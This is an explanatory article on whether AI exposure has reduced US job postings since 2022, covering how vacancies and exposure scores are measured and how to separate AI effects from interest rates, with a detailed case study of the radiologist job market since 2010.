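# Has AI exposure reduced job postings for radiologists and other skilled workers?

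## Job postings, AI exposure and the two shocks of 2022

US employers have advertised far fewer jobs since the spring of 2022, and postings have fallen most in occupations whose work generative AI can partly do. Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. The best-known example, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI explains, because in 2022 US interest rates also rose more sharply than they had in four decades and the hiring boom that followed the pandemic ended. Hospitals still find radiologists hard to hire, however, despite a well-known 2016 forecast that AI would soon replace them.

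Most of the evidence comes from job postings, which are job advertisements counted online. A posting shows an intention to hire, not a completed hire. A vacancy is an unfilled position that an employer is trying to fill, whether or not it is advertised online.

### Counting vacancies and adverts

Every month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of workplaces about their vacancies for its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. It counts a position as open if, on the last business day of the month, there is work to do, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the workplace. By that definition, the country had 7.0 million openings in February 2020, a record 12.3 million in March 2022 and 6.6 million in December 2025. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) gives the latest figure.

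Nearly every estimate of the decline starts from the 2022 peak, so it matters whether the peak was real. Some economists suspected that companies with several sites had reported the same remote job at each of them. BLS researchers went through 91,809 survey reports from June 2021 to May 2022 and flagged 0.08 percent as likely double counts. They also found that between 2019–20 and 2021–22 the share of positions that were open rose by 2.3 percentage points at businesses with a single site, which cannot make this mistake, and by 2.0 points at businesses with several. Double counting would have made the rise larger at businesses with several sites. A smaller doubt remains because fewer employers now answer the survey, and those that still do may be unusual.

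The survey's main drawback for studying AI is that the BLS publishes it by industry, region and size of employer, not by occupation. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, with finance and insurance up 162,000 and professional and business services up 108,000. Those two gains add up to more than the total increase, so openings elsewhere fell on balance. Both industries employ many people in AI-exposed work, but a bank's openings include branch managers and security guards as well as programmers, and the survey doesn't separate them.

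Researchers who want data by occupation therefore turn to online adverts, and in the United States they usually buy the data from Lightcast, formerly called Burning Glass. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes programs that copy adverts from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. The programs skip adverts they have already taken from the same site, and a second check compares job title, employer and location across sites and treats any match within 60 days as the same posting. These steps remove up to 80 percent of the collected adverts. Hand-written rules then assign the remaining postings to occupations, and a machine-learning model classifies those that no rule fits.

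These procedures affect the counts. An employer that advertises one job continuously for a year adds six new postings to the data, because the 60-day window keeps expiring. A position that nobody will take can therefore generate more postings than one that fills in a week, which matters for any occupation with a shortage. Conversely, a hospital that wants five nurses may publish one advert, and the duplicate check would tend to merge five identical adverts for the same town. Lightcast also reclassifies its entire history every month with its newest software, so two studies that download data for the same period on different dates may start from slightly different numbers.

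Coverage is also uneven. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, treat the Lightcast data as covering practically all jobs posted online, and cite earlier work that found its mix of occupations and industries representative. But they warn against comparisons over long periods because the kinds of jobs employers post online have changed from year to year. FRED Blog's *How to read Indeed job posting data* (2020) adds that the online share of job adverts had been growing steadily. A rising count over a decade may therefore partly reflect employers moving their adverts online. The problem is smaller over two or three years, but it remains if one occupation's adverts move online faster than another's.

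The other common source is the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, which publishes a daily index of job postings. The index is a seasonally adjusted seven-day average, with 1 February 2020 set at 100. The Hiring Lab sorts postings by job title into its own occupational groups. Indeed gathers postings from across the internet, not only from paying advertisers, and removes duplicates. An occupation whose index rose to 200 in early 2022 and then returned to 100 has lost half its postings since the peak but still has as many as just before the pandemic.

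The Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that online postings track official vacancy figures well in several countries, including through the collapse of early 2020 and the rebound, even though one posting does not necessarily equal one opening. This supports using postings to measure economy-wide changes in vacancies, but it is weaker support for comparing narrow occupations, because the official survey has no figures at that level to check the postings against.

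The link between job adverts and hires also depends on how easy it is to advertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market* notes that because posting online costs little, firms can hold a vacancy open for a long time while they wait for the ideal applicant. AI has made advertising easier still. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, ran a large experiment on an online labour market that offered randomly selected employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing, but they did not make more hires. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the posts were more generic.

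If postings rise by 19 percent and hires stay level, each posting yields about 16 percent fewer hires. The experiment covered a single online marketplace, and companies that recruit permanent staff have other costs besides writing the posting, so the figure may not apply to the whole economy. Even so, AI may have kept the number of postings up since 2022 while hiring weakened. If employers in exposed fields use AI to write postings more than others do, posting data would understate a fall in demand in those fields.

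### Three ways to score exposure

To link job postings to AI, researchers need to know which occupations AI could affect. AI exposure scores measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. Almost all these scores start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks and required abilities.

The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, written mostly by researchers at OpenAI. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without loss of quality. Each task received one of these ratings:

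- E0, no exposure: the model saves little time or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, halves the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: the model alone does not halve the time, but a program built on top of it could.

Their preferred score, beta, is the share of tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2. The half weight accounts for the additional investment the software would require.

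Take an invented job, a claims handler at an insurance company, with ten tasks. Three are drafting letters, summarising files and putting decisions into plain language, all of which a chatbot can speed up directly (E1). Four need a link to the company's own systems: checking a claim against the policy, recording payments, flagging odd patterns and booking inspections (E2). The last three are inspecting damaged cars, calming upset customers in person and testifying in court (E0). Then

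beta = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 5 / 10 = 0.5.

A job with ten E2 tasks would also score 0.5, and so would one with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks, although the second job could change at once and the first could change little until somebody writes the software. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually count core tasks double. If the claims handler's core tasks are two of the E1 tasks, one E2 task and all three E0 tasks, the score falls to 7.5 / 16, or 0.47.

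Eloundou and colleagues applied the rubric together with contractors who already reviewed language-model output for OpenAI, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately. The humans and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure (E1) about 81 percent of the time. But each side rated only about one task in seven as directly exposed, so assigning E1 ratings at random at that rate would produce agreement on roughly 75 percent of tasks. The correlation between their direct-exposure ratings was only 0.22. For beta it was 0.59, which still makes beta a shaky guide to any single task. The two sets of beta scores lined up well when Eloundou and colleagues averaged tasks up to whole occupations, so beta is usable for ranking occupations.

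The contractors mostly did not know which occupation a work activity belonged to. The measure is also dated, because its rubric described models of the GPT-3.5 generation. By this measure, 19 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. Raters judging the models of late 2026 would presumably put the share higher.

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a score called observed exposure, based on records of how people use its model Claude. A task counts only if it is feasible according to beta and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that users hand over entirely score 1, and tasks they work on together with Claude score 0.5. Anthropic then averages these scores across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. If the claims handler's ten tasks take equal time, and users hand over one of them to Claude and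 collaborate with it on another, the job's observed exposure is about (1 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.15, compared with a beta of 0.5.

Real occupations show similar gaps. A language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic found Claude in use for 33 percent. Programmers had the highest figure of any occupation, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had jobs with no measurable use. Authorising repeat prescriptions, a task the earlier raters marked as fully exposed, never appeared in the usage records.

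Usage data reflect what people do with AI, but they cover only Claude's customers and miss companies whose staff all use a rival's model. Programmers are heavy users of Claude, so some of their lead may be specific to Claude rather than true of AI in general. Anthropic also hasn't settled on a single formula. A January 2026 report from the company weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeded at them and by their importance to the job.

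Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, measure exposure through abilities instead of tasks. Their AI Occupational Exposure index, first built before ChatGPT existed, links AI applications such as image recognition or translation to the human abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities closely related to AI applications. The 2023 version uses only the link to language modelling. The index is useful for ranking occupations, but it does not measure a share of tasks, as beta does, or assess whether a model can finish any particular piece of work.

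*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared exposure measures from many studies and found that they converge on high-wage occupations. They differ more on lower-paid ones. According to an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, several clerical and office occupations rank high on what AI could do and low on what people currently use it for. A study that sorts occupations by beta will therefore put those clerks in its exposed group, while one that sorts by usage may put them in the comparison group, and this choice can determine the result. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) sets its threshold for high exposure at 0.2 on Anthropic's measure, which would put the invented claims handler in the low-exposure group.

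### From exposure to replacement

A high exposure score does not mean that employers have installed AI, or that those who have installed it have cut jobs. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them. If AI halves the time the claims handler spends on letters, the handler might handle twice as many claims, the insurer might employ fewer handlers, or lower prices might bring in more customers and more claims. The outcome depends on demand, on how much of the job the remaining tasks take up, and on law and habit. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure scores for rating whether automation is feasible while leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast it comes.

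AI adoption, meaning actual use by a firm or workplace, must be measured separately from exposure, and estimates vary with the question asked. Liu and Webber use a Census Bureau survey in which about 10 percent of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services. The figure jumped when the Bureau changed the wording in November 2025 to ask about any business function. Brookings puts the share of firms using AI in any capacity at under a fifth. Surveys of workers give far higher numbers. One cited by Liu and Webber found that 46 percent used language models at work in the summer of 2025. Much of the difference is because the business survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and because employees use chatbots that their employers never bought.

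The New York Fed reports that among firms in its district that have adopted AI, significantly more are retraining workers in exposed jobs than are reducing hiring.

### A decline that began too early

The main difficulty with blaming ChatGPT for the fall in postings is that the fall began before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) ranked occupations by beta and counted their adverts in Lightcast data. They found that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply during the rest of the year. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It released the interface that let companies build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software on 1 March 2023, and ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with the data protection that large companies demand,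 on 28 August 2023.

Official vacancy figures follow the same pattern. Openings fell by 5.75 million between March 2022 and December 2025. Of that decline, 1.67 million, or 29 percent, had occurred by the end of November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody could have replaced staff with it that summer. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, doubt that it mattered in the following months either, because early models often made things up and companies take time to redesign their work. They blame interest rates, and think the industries with the most exposed jobs are especially sensitive to them. Their point about adoption is strong for early 2023 but weaker for later years. It also doesn't account for employers that might stop advertising junior posts because they expect AI to do the work next year, before they have bought or installed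 anything.

The decline in job postings began before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused the turning point, but the timing doesn't show how much it added to the decline afterwards. Interest rates stayed high throughout 2023, as the business versions of ChatGPT arrived, and from then on both shocks affected the same occupations.

### Comparing the exposed with the less exposed

The standard way of separating them is a difference-in-differences: compare the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. In an invented example, postings in exposed occupations fall from 100 to 70 and postings in all other occupations fall from 100 to 80. The exposed group lost 30 and the rest lost 20. The difference between the two changes is

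(70 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −30 + 20 = −10.

The method attributes the 20-point drop shared by both groups to general forces, such as a slowing economy, and the exposed group's further 10-point drop to exposure. Exposed postings ended at 70 rather than 80, which is 12.5 percent lower than if they had kept pace with the rest.

The calculation assumes that without AI both groups would have moved alike, so exposed postings would also have fallen to 80. No data can fully confirm this. Suppose instead that software companies and banks cut back more than restaurants and hospitals when borrowing becomes expensive, and that exposed postings would have fallen to 72 without AI. AI would then account for 2 points, but the calculation would still give 10. Interest rates would be a confounder, another cause that hits exposed occupations harder and whose effect is mistaken for AI's. Brookings lists other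 candidates: employers may have over-hired more in exposed occupations during the pandemic, and these occupations may suit remote work better, or may differ in their dependence on immigrant workers or in how tariffs affect them.

A partial check is to look at the period before the event. The same invented figures, with one more date filled in, show why:

| Postings (March 2022 = 100) | March 2022 | November 2022 | End of 2024 |
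|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Other occupations | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Gap | 0 | −5 | −10 |

Half of the gap opened before ChatGPT existed. Economists call this a pre-trend, and it suggests that something else was already pushing the groups apart. Counting only the 5 points that opened after November does not solve the problem, because the earlier cause may have continued at a slower pace and produced those points too. They would be better evidence of an AI effect if the gap had been flat until November and widened only afterwards, or if it had widened most where firms were adopting AI fastest.

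Even if the two groups moved in parallel before 2022, comparing them can mislead, because AI can also affect the comparison group. An employer that needs fewer copywriters may spend the savings on sales staff. If 5 postings move from the exposed group to the comparison group this way, the gap between them grows by 10 while the total number of postings stays the same. Liu and Webber allow for such shifts when they study the total postings of firms and industries instead of single occupations. The comparison can also miss a real effect. If AI reduced hiring by the same proportion in every occupation, the groups' relative postings would not change, and a difference-in-differences would show no effect.

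## The job market for American radiologists from 2010 to 2026

Radiologists are doctors who read X-rays, CT and MRI scans and report on them to other doctors. Some, called interventional radiologists, also use live images to guide procedures such as reopening a blocked artery. Software that finds patterns in medical images is older than ChatGPT, and by 2016 a leading computer scientist was predicting that it would soon outperform radiologists. Radiology therefore allows a longer test of AI's effect on hiring than most occupations do. It also had a hiring slump too early for modern AI to have caused it.

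### The slump of 2011 to 2013

In the early 2010s American radiologists had trouble finding work. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital studied the job board of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's main US association, from October 2010 to June 2013. In an average month 168 new job seekers joined the board and employers added 84 new postings, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Competitive Job Market for Radiologists* (2014). Neither number changed significantly between 2011 and 2012, although average clicks on the postings more than doubled. Competition was worst each autumn, probably because trainees who finish the following summer start looking then.

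The ratio of two seekers to every posting does not measure unemployment, because some seekers already had jobs and practices also hired through referrals and word of mouth. Still, recruiters described a shortage of jobs. In an undated Radiology Today article, one said that candidates would "take a job just about anywhere" and that practices had begun to prefer people with ties to the area because they expected others to leave once the market improved.

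Radiology Business' *Private practice work makes up majority of radiology job openings* quotes a later study from the same hospital that lists the usual explanations: less use of imaging, faster work by each radiologist, postponed retirements, and billions of dollars in cuts since 2006 to radiology payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The researchers offered these as theories and did not measure how much each contributed.

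Postponed retirement alone could have had a large effect. Diagnostic Imaging's *Physician shortage too many radiologists* reported an ACR committee's finding that about 7 percent of radiologists, some 2,200 to 2,300 people, were still working past 65, partly because of economic conditions. Training programmes offered 1,090 places in 2010, so the radiologists over 65 held about as many jobs as two years of new trainees would need.

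Of the possible causes of weaker hiring, faster work most resembles the effect AI might have. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. A study at Vancouver General Hospital found that within a year the change raised output per radiologist by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT, according to Inside Story. While doctors were ordering more scans every year, the added demand could absorb this increase. Once imaging stopped growing and Medicare paid less for each scan, practices had less reason to hire. This account fits the order of events, but nobody has shown that digital imaging would have reduced the number of jobs if scan volumes had kept rising.

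If the same figures had appeared in 2023, many people would have blamed AI for them.

### Hinton's forecast

The market was already recovering by the time of the famous prediction. The Massachusetts researchers counted more than 1,700 openings on the ACR board between June 2014 and June 2015, or about 140 a month, up from 84 a few years earlier. The ACR's workforce survey projected less hiring in 2013, but by 2017 it projected more openings for the fourth year in a row, according to Radiology Business' *Learning from a year’s worth of radiology job postings*. In AuntMinnie's *Why is the job market for radiologists improving*, recruiter Daniel Corbett dates the improvement to 2015.

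In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He said people should "stop training radiologists now" (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

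Hinton forecast what software could do and advised on how many doctors to train, and the job market tests only the advice. Radiology training takes five or six years. If programmes had taken nobody from 2017 on, the first missing class would have been due to finish in about 2022, and by 2026 hospitals would have lacked at least four classes of more than a thousand radiologists each, or about a tenth of the workforce.

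Radiology residency programmes expanded. A residency is the period of hospital training that an American doctor must complete to practise a specialty. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* summarises the main data series on this expansion, which a group at Yale led by Ajay Malhotra assembled.

| Measure | 2010 | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology residency places | 1,090 | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |
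| Radiologists in residency | 4,584 | 5,630 (2024) | +23% |
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| Practising radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 | 11.5 (2022) | +4% |

The number of practising radiologists grew more slowly than the number of training places, partly because training takes so long that nobody who started after 2017 could have been practising by 2022. Radiologists have also been leaving the workforce faster. The American College of Radiology puts the share who left at 1.1 percent in 2014, 2.0 percent in 2019 and 2.5 percent in 2022. With 38,306 radiologists in 2022, the increase from 1.1 to 2.5 percent means about 540 more departures a year, whereas programmes had added only 359 places since 2010. Most of the rise in departures came before the pandemic, and the College suspects burnout.

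Other headcounts conflict. The College's research institute found 17.3 percent more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted 1 percent fewer active radiologists in 2021 than in 2007, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Hospitals grapple with radiologist shortage*. The periods differ, and presumably so do the definitions of an active radiologist, but no count shows a collapse after 2016.

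### Why listings minus graduates is not a shortage

From 2014 to 2023, employers placed 31,825 listings on the ACR's job board, and about 10,180 trainees were due to finish a residency in diagnostic radiology. HealthManagement (2025) puts the national shortage at about 1,500 radiologists, with roughly 37,500 in practice. That shortage is much smaller than the difference of 21,645 between listings and trainees. If 21,645 radiologists were missing, hospitals would lack more than a third of the radiologists they needed.

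Subtracting the number of new graduates from the number of job listings does not measure the shortage of radiologists, because radiologists who change jobs also create listings. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist in Ohio retires and the hospital advertises the post. It hires a radiologist from Indiana, whose hospital then advertises and hires one from Illinois, and the Illinois hospital advertises and hires a new graduate. All three hospitals are then fully staffed, although there were three listings and only one graduate.

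Listings exceeded graduates by about 2,160 a year, or roughly 6 percent of the workforce. If 6 percent of radiologists changed employers through the board each year, that would be enough to explain the whole gap without any shortage. Fewer moves would be needed if some employers advertised the same post more than once.

Changes of ownership add to the turnover. Companies such as Radiology Partners have been buying private practices, and they usually offer doctors who were not yet partners much lower salaries than those doctors had expected to earn. Many resign and the company has to replace them, according to AuntMinnie's *Why the sizzling radiologist job market will stay hot*. When the article appeared, a third of the open positions on the ACR's job board were with such companies. A buyout can therefore lead to several job listings even if the practice has no more scans to read than before.

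The gap between listings and graduates also widened over the decade, which is better evidence of growing demand than the size of the gap. But buy-outs and resignations became more common, and employers may have moved more of their advertising to the job board. Either change could have widened the gap without any growth in demand.

Radiology as a whole had about three job listings for every graduate. The ratio was lower for jobs purely in neuroradiology, which deals with the brain and spine, at about 1.4 to one (2,748 listings for 1,933 specialists finishing their training).

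### Four counts for 2026

Recent articles give very different numbers of open radiology jobs, although most of the numbers come from one company, RadBoard. It is a recruiting platform for radiologists, so it has a commercial interest in a busy market. It collects job ads from the American College of Radiology's job board, LinkedIn and about 16 other sites.

| Number | Period | What RadBoard counted |
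|---|---|---|
| 4,333 | January to March 2026 | Listings analysed for its yearly market report |
| 7,469 | May 2026 | Listings open at that time |
| About 20,800 | 78 days | All postings, including repeats |
| About 11,000 | The same 78 days | Postings left after it removed repeats |

The first number comes from Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, the second from Quiroz-Gutierrez, and the last two from RT Medical's summary of an article in the newsletter The Imaging Wire.

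Much of the disagreement arises because the two figures measure different things. The May figure is the number of adverts open at one time, while the 20,800 is the number that appeared over eleven weeks, or about 267 a day. If an average advert stays up for 28 days, about 7,500 (267 × 28) will be open at any moment, so the two counts could describe the same market.

Repeated postings are an even bigger problem for estimating the number of jobs. At least 47 percent of the postings in the 78-day count advertised a role that had already been posted, and the true share is probably higher. Repeats are harder to find when the work is remote, because an employer can advertise the same job in several states. In RadBoard's first-quarter report, 49 percent of the positions at radiology groups owned by private equity firms were fully remote.

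Some of the confusion arose in the reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article first appeared in Fortune in May. AllMind's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, a machine-written summary of that version, gives "roughly 4,333 open listings" as of March, but RadBoard had described 4,333 as the number of listings it analysed from the whole quarter. The July version of the article gives 7,469 for May. If the two numbers were comparable, openings would have risen by 72 percent in about two months, which is very unlikely.

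These counts are not a reliable measure of vacancies. If they were, the May figure would mean one open job for every five practising radiologists, but the estimated shortage is 1,500, or one for every 25.

### How long the posts stay open

The time to fill a post is a better sign of scarcity than the number of adverts, but it also depends on who measures it. Recruiters took a median of 188 days to fill a radiologist position, according to a 2026 benchmarking report from the Association for Advancing Physician and Provider Recruitment, quoted in Medicus' *Navigating the radiologist shortage*. *Where Things Stand with the Radiologist Shortage* (Hall, 2025) cites an earlier report from the same association, which found that about half of the searches for radiologists in 2023 had not produced a hire. Medicus, which relayed both figures, supplies temporary doctors and benefits when hospitals expect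 a long search.

RadBoard's figures seem to describe a much easier market, but they probably count many unfilled jobs as filled. In its 78-day study, a quarter of the adverts disappeared within a week and another 12 percent within two weeks, and the company treats these as filled jobs. Hospitals seldom interview and hire a doctor in seven days, and many of these adverts were probably going to be reposted. The study was also too short to follow the slowest searches to their end.

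The share of open adverts that were over 60 days old is a more useful measure. It was about 20 percent nationally in May 2026, or 1,470 of the 7,469. In the 78-day study, the share was 68 percent in Nebraska, 41 percent in Minnesota and 35 percent in Washington, but only 15 percent in Texas and 14 percent in New York. Jobs in the slow markets also paid less, about $550,000 a year compared with $725,000 in the fast ones.

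RadBoard concludes that the shortage is limited to places where radiologists don't want to live. But a national shortage could also leave the longest vacancies in those places, because radiologists with several offers would choose to work elsewhere. When jobs were scarce during the slump, practices in unpopular places could choose among candidates who were willing to go anywhere. The pay gap suggests that some employers could fill their vacancies by offering more, although a small rural hospital may not have the money.

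### What rising pay adds

Pay and vacancies for radiologists have both risen in the United States, and by most counts the number of radiologists has grown too. Demand must therefore have grown faster than supply. If hospitals wanted fewer radiologists because software was doing part of the work, they would advertise fewer posts and have little reason to raise salaries. If supply were shrinking while demand stayed level, pay and vacancies would both rise, but fewer radiologists would be at work.

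Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, while the number of radiologists grew by about 10 percent in ten years. The population is older, more people have health insurance, and doctors order more scans for each patient. Researchers from the ACR and a radiology managers' association surveyed practices in December 2022 and January 2023 and wrote that examinations per patient had "exploded", according to AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

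Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before, according to a survey of doctors by the medical website Medscape. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, puts the average at $609,684, an increase of 6.6 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Salaries offered to radiologists averaged $371,000 in 2018 and $387,000 in 2019, according to data from the recruiting firm Merritt Hawkins reported in Yee's *Radiology ranks in top 10 for job searches*. Starting offers exclude much of what an established partner earns, so comparing them with the later figures does not reliably show how much pay rose over those years.

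Job postings are a poor guide to pay. RadBoard's first-quarter report gives an average maximum salary of $672,000, which reflects the top of employers' advertised ranges rather than the salaries they end up paying.

### Radiology and other specialties

The United States is short of doctors in general, so a shortage of radiologists is weak evidence about the effect of AI on radiology. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration projects that the supply of all physicians will meet 88 percent of demand by 2038. For radiologists, it projects 90 percent, according to the American College of Radiology. A reasonable test of AI's effect is whether radiology has done worse than specialties with fewer AI products. Most of the AI tools marketed to hospitals are for radiology, as Carey notes, so nearly any other specialty can serve as the comparison.

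Radiologists' pay rose by 9 percent in 2025, compared with an average of about 3 percent for all doctors, according to the Medscape survey data in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. If AI were replacing radiologists, their pay should have risen more slowly than other doctors'. One year of survey data is noisy, but radiology was also the only specialty among Doximity's ten fastest-growing for pay in both 2024 and 2025. Cardiology and anaesthesiology were among Medscape's leaders too, so ageing patients may explain part of radiology's advantage.

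Radiology was still among the most recruited medical specialties in 2025. It ranked sixth in 2019 by Merritt Hawkins' count of searches and seventh in 2025 by Doximity's count of job postings. The two firms use different data, so the one-place difference isn't evidence of a decline.

Radiology residency places increased by 66 percent between 2002 and 2025, while places across all specialties increased by 89 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026). Together with the 33 percent growth in radiology places since 2010, these figures imply that radiology places grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 2002 to 2010 and by 1.9 percent a year afterwards. Hospitals may have slowed their expansion because they expected AI to read scans, but the slower period also includes the slump, when there was little reason to train more radiologists.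 A comparison that starts in 2002 cannot separate the effect of the slump from that of Hinton's forecast.

### Has AI had no effect at all?

Commentators often cite radiology as proof that AI does not take jobs. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened". He is right that AI has not replaced radiologists on the scale people feared in 2016, but this doesn't show that AI has had no effect on hiring, because nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would have wanted without it.

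National totals can rule out large job losses, but they can't show whether AI has replaced a small amount of labor while demand grew. For example, if AI saved 38,306 radiologists 3 percent of their working time, a hypothetical figure, the time saved would equal the work of about 1,150 people. If the country is still short 1,500 radiologists, the shortage without AI would have been about 2,650. Hospitals would have advertised more and perhaps paid more, but the market would have looked much as it does now, with long searches and rising salaries.

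AI may also have increased demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the growth in scans to approved AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. If that is right, comparing radiologists' employment before and after the tools arrived would combine the effects of the work AI saved and the extra scans it helped create. Herpfer adds that reading images is only part of the job, so doctors who spend less time on it can spend more on consultations and procedures.

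Comparing individual hospitals raises a different problem, because staffing shortages may lead hospitals to buy AI. A radiologist shortage is pushing hospitals to buy AI to add capacity rather than replace radiologists, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). MedScout sells market data to medical companies and has an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible. If understaffed hospitals buy the most AI, hospitals with AI will have more vacancies than the rest, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI creates jobs for radiologists. The order of events would settle the question, since vacancies should come before AI purchases if shortages are driving them.

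Job postings are weak evidence of how much employers use AI. RadBoard found that 82.4 percent of its first-quarter listings did not mention AI, and called this a gap between hype and reality, but an employer can use AI every day without mentioning it in a posting.

### Whether fear of AI reduced supply

Fear of AI could also have contributed to the shortage. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Fortune that talk of replacement may discourage medical students from entering the field and leave the country with fewer radiologists. In GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a radiologist named Demehri recalls that there was already anxiety about AI in the field in 2015 and 2016.

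American medical graduates get their residencies through the Match, a national system that pairs applicants with programmes based on how each ranks the other. The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology fell 14 percent, from a peak of 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026, according to figures from the radiologist Francis Deng reported by RT Medical (2026). RT Medical's *Match day radiology 2026* suggests uncertainty about AI and about the economics of radiology as causes, but apparently no one has surveyed the people who chose not to apply.

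Other specialties also declined over the same period, although their students had heard no warning like Hinton's. Family medicine filled 83.6 percent of its places in 2026, down from 85 percent, and paediatrics filled 94.4 percent, down 0.9 points, although psychiatry filled 97.4 percent, according to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). Changes in immigration policy also made the Match harder for foreign doctors who need a visa. AI may still have contributed to radiology's decline, but a fall in applications after 2023 is not distinctive enough to prove it.

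Even if fear of AI explained the whole decline in applicants, it would hardly have affected the number of radiologists so far. Applicants still outnumber training places, so the number of places limits how many radiologists the country trains. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reports 1,759 applicants for 1,451 places in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) counts 1,478 places in 2026, when 1,741 people applied for diagnostic radiology alone. Fear could lower the quality of applicants, or begin to leave places empty if the decline continued for several more years.

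Students put off radiology by AI cannot explain much of the current shortage, because training takes so long. A student put off in 2023 would have become a radiologist in about 2028 or 2029, and hospitals were struggling to recruit long before then. Students put off by Hinton's speech in 2016 would have been radiologists by now, but programmes kept adding places after it.

A real shortage of candidates appears one stage later, in the fellowships where most radiologists spend a year or more learning a subspecialty after residency. The June 2026 fellowship match filled 704 of 912 radiology places, and only 23 of the 727 applicants did not get one, according to the *2026 Radiology MRS Report* (2026) from NRMP, the organisation that runs the Match. Fear of AI is an unlikely reason for the 208 empty places, because these applicants had already committed themselves to radiology. Past limits on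 residency places are a more plausible explanation, and some graduates may also be going straight into well-paid jobs.

### The wrong starting date

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes little sense as the start of radiologists' exposure to AI, because the AI that Hinton had in mind in 2016 recognises patterns in images. Hospitals were buying image-reading software for years before ChatGPT, and each bought it at a different time. Studies of job postings usually use ChatGPT's release as the starting date, including an event study of postings across the economy on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog.

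An event study of radiologist postings around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would treat years when some hospitals already had AI as the period before AI. If image-reading software had gradually reduced hiring from 2018, the reduction would appear as a pre-trend and count as evidence against an AI effect. The relevant date is when each hospital started using the software. ChatGPT's release is more relevant to report writing, because language models can help draft reports.

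The published exposure scores have the same weakness. Tools for Humans' *will AI replace radiologists* gives radiologists an exposure of 19.9 percent, which it attributes to Anthropic, and reports no AI use for 27 of the occupation's 30 tasks. The site is a second-hand source, but its numbers would fit a score weighted by the time spent on each task if the other three tasks take up at least a fifth of a radiologist's day.

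A score of 0.199 would put radiologists just below the 0.2 threshold that the New York Fed uses for high exposure. The profession best known for a forecast that AI would replace it would then be in the low-exposure comparison group. The score is low because hospitals' image-reading software does not appear in the records of Claude's use. Beta does not capture such software either. Felten, Raj and Seamans's original index suits radiologists better than either score because it covers image recognition.

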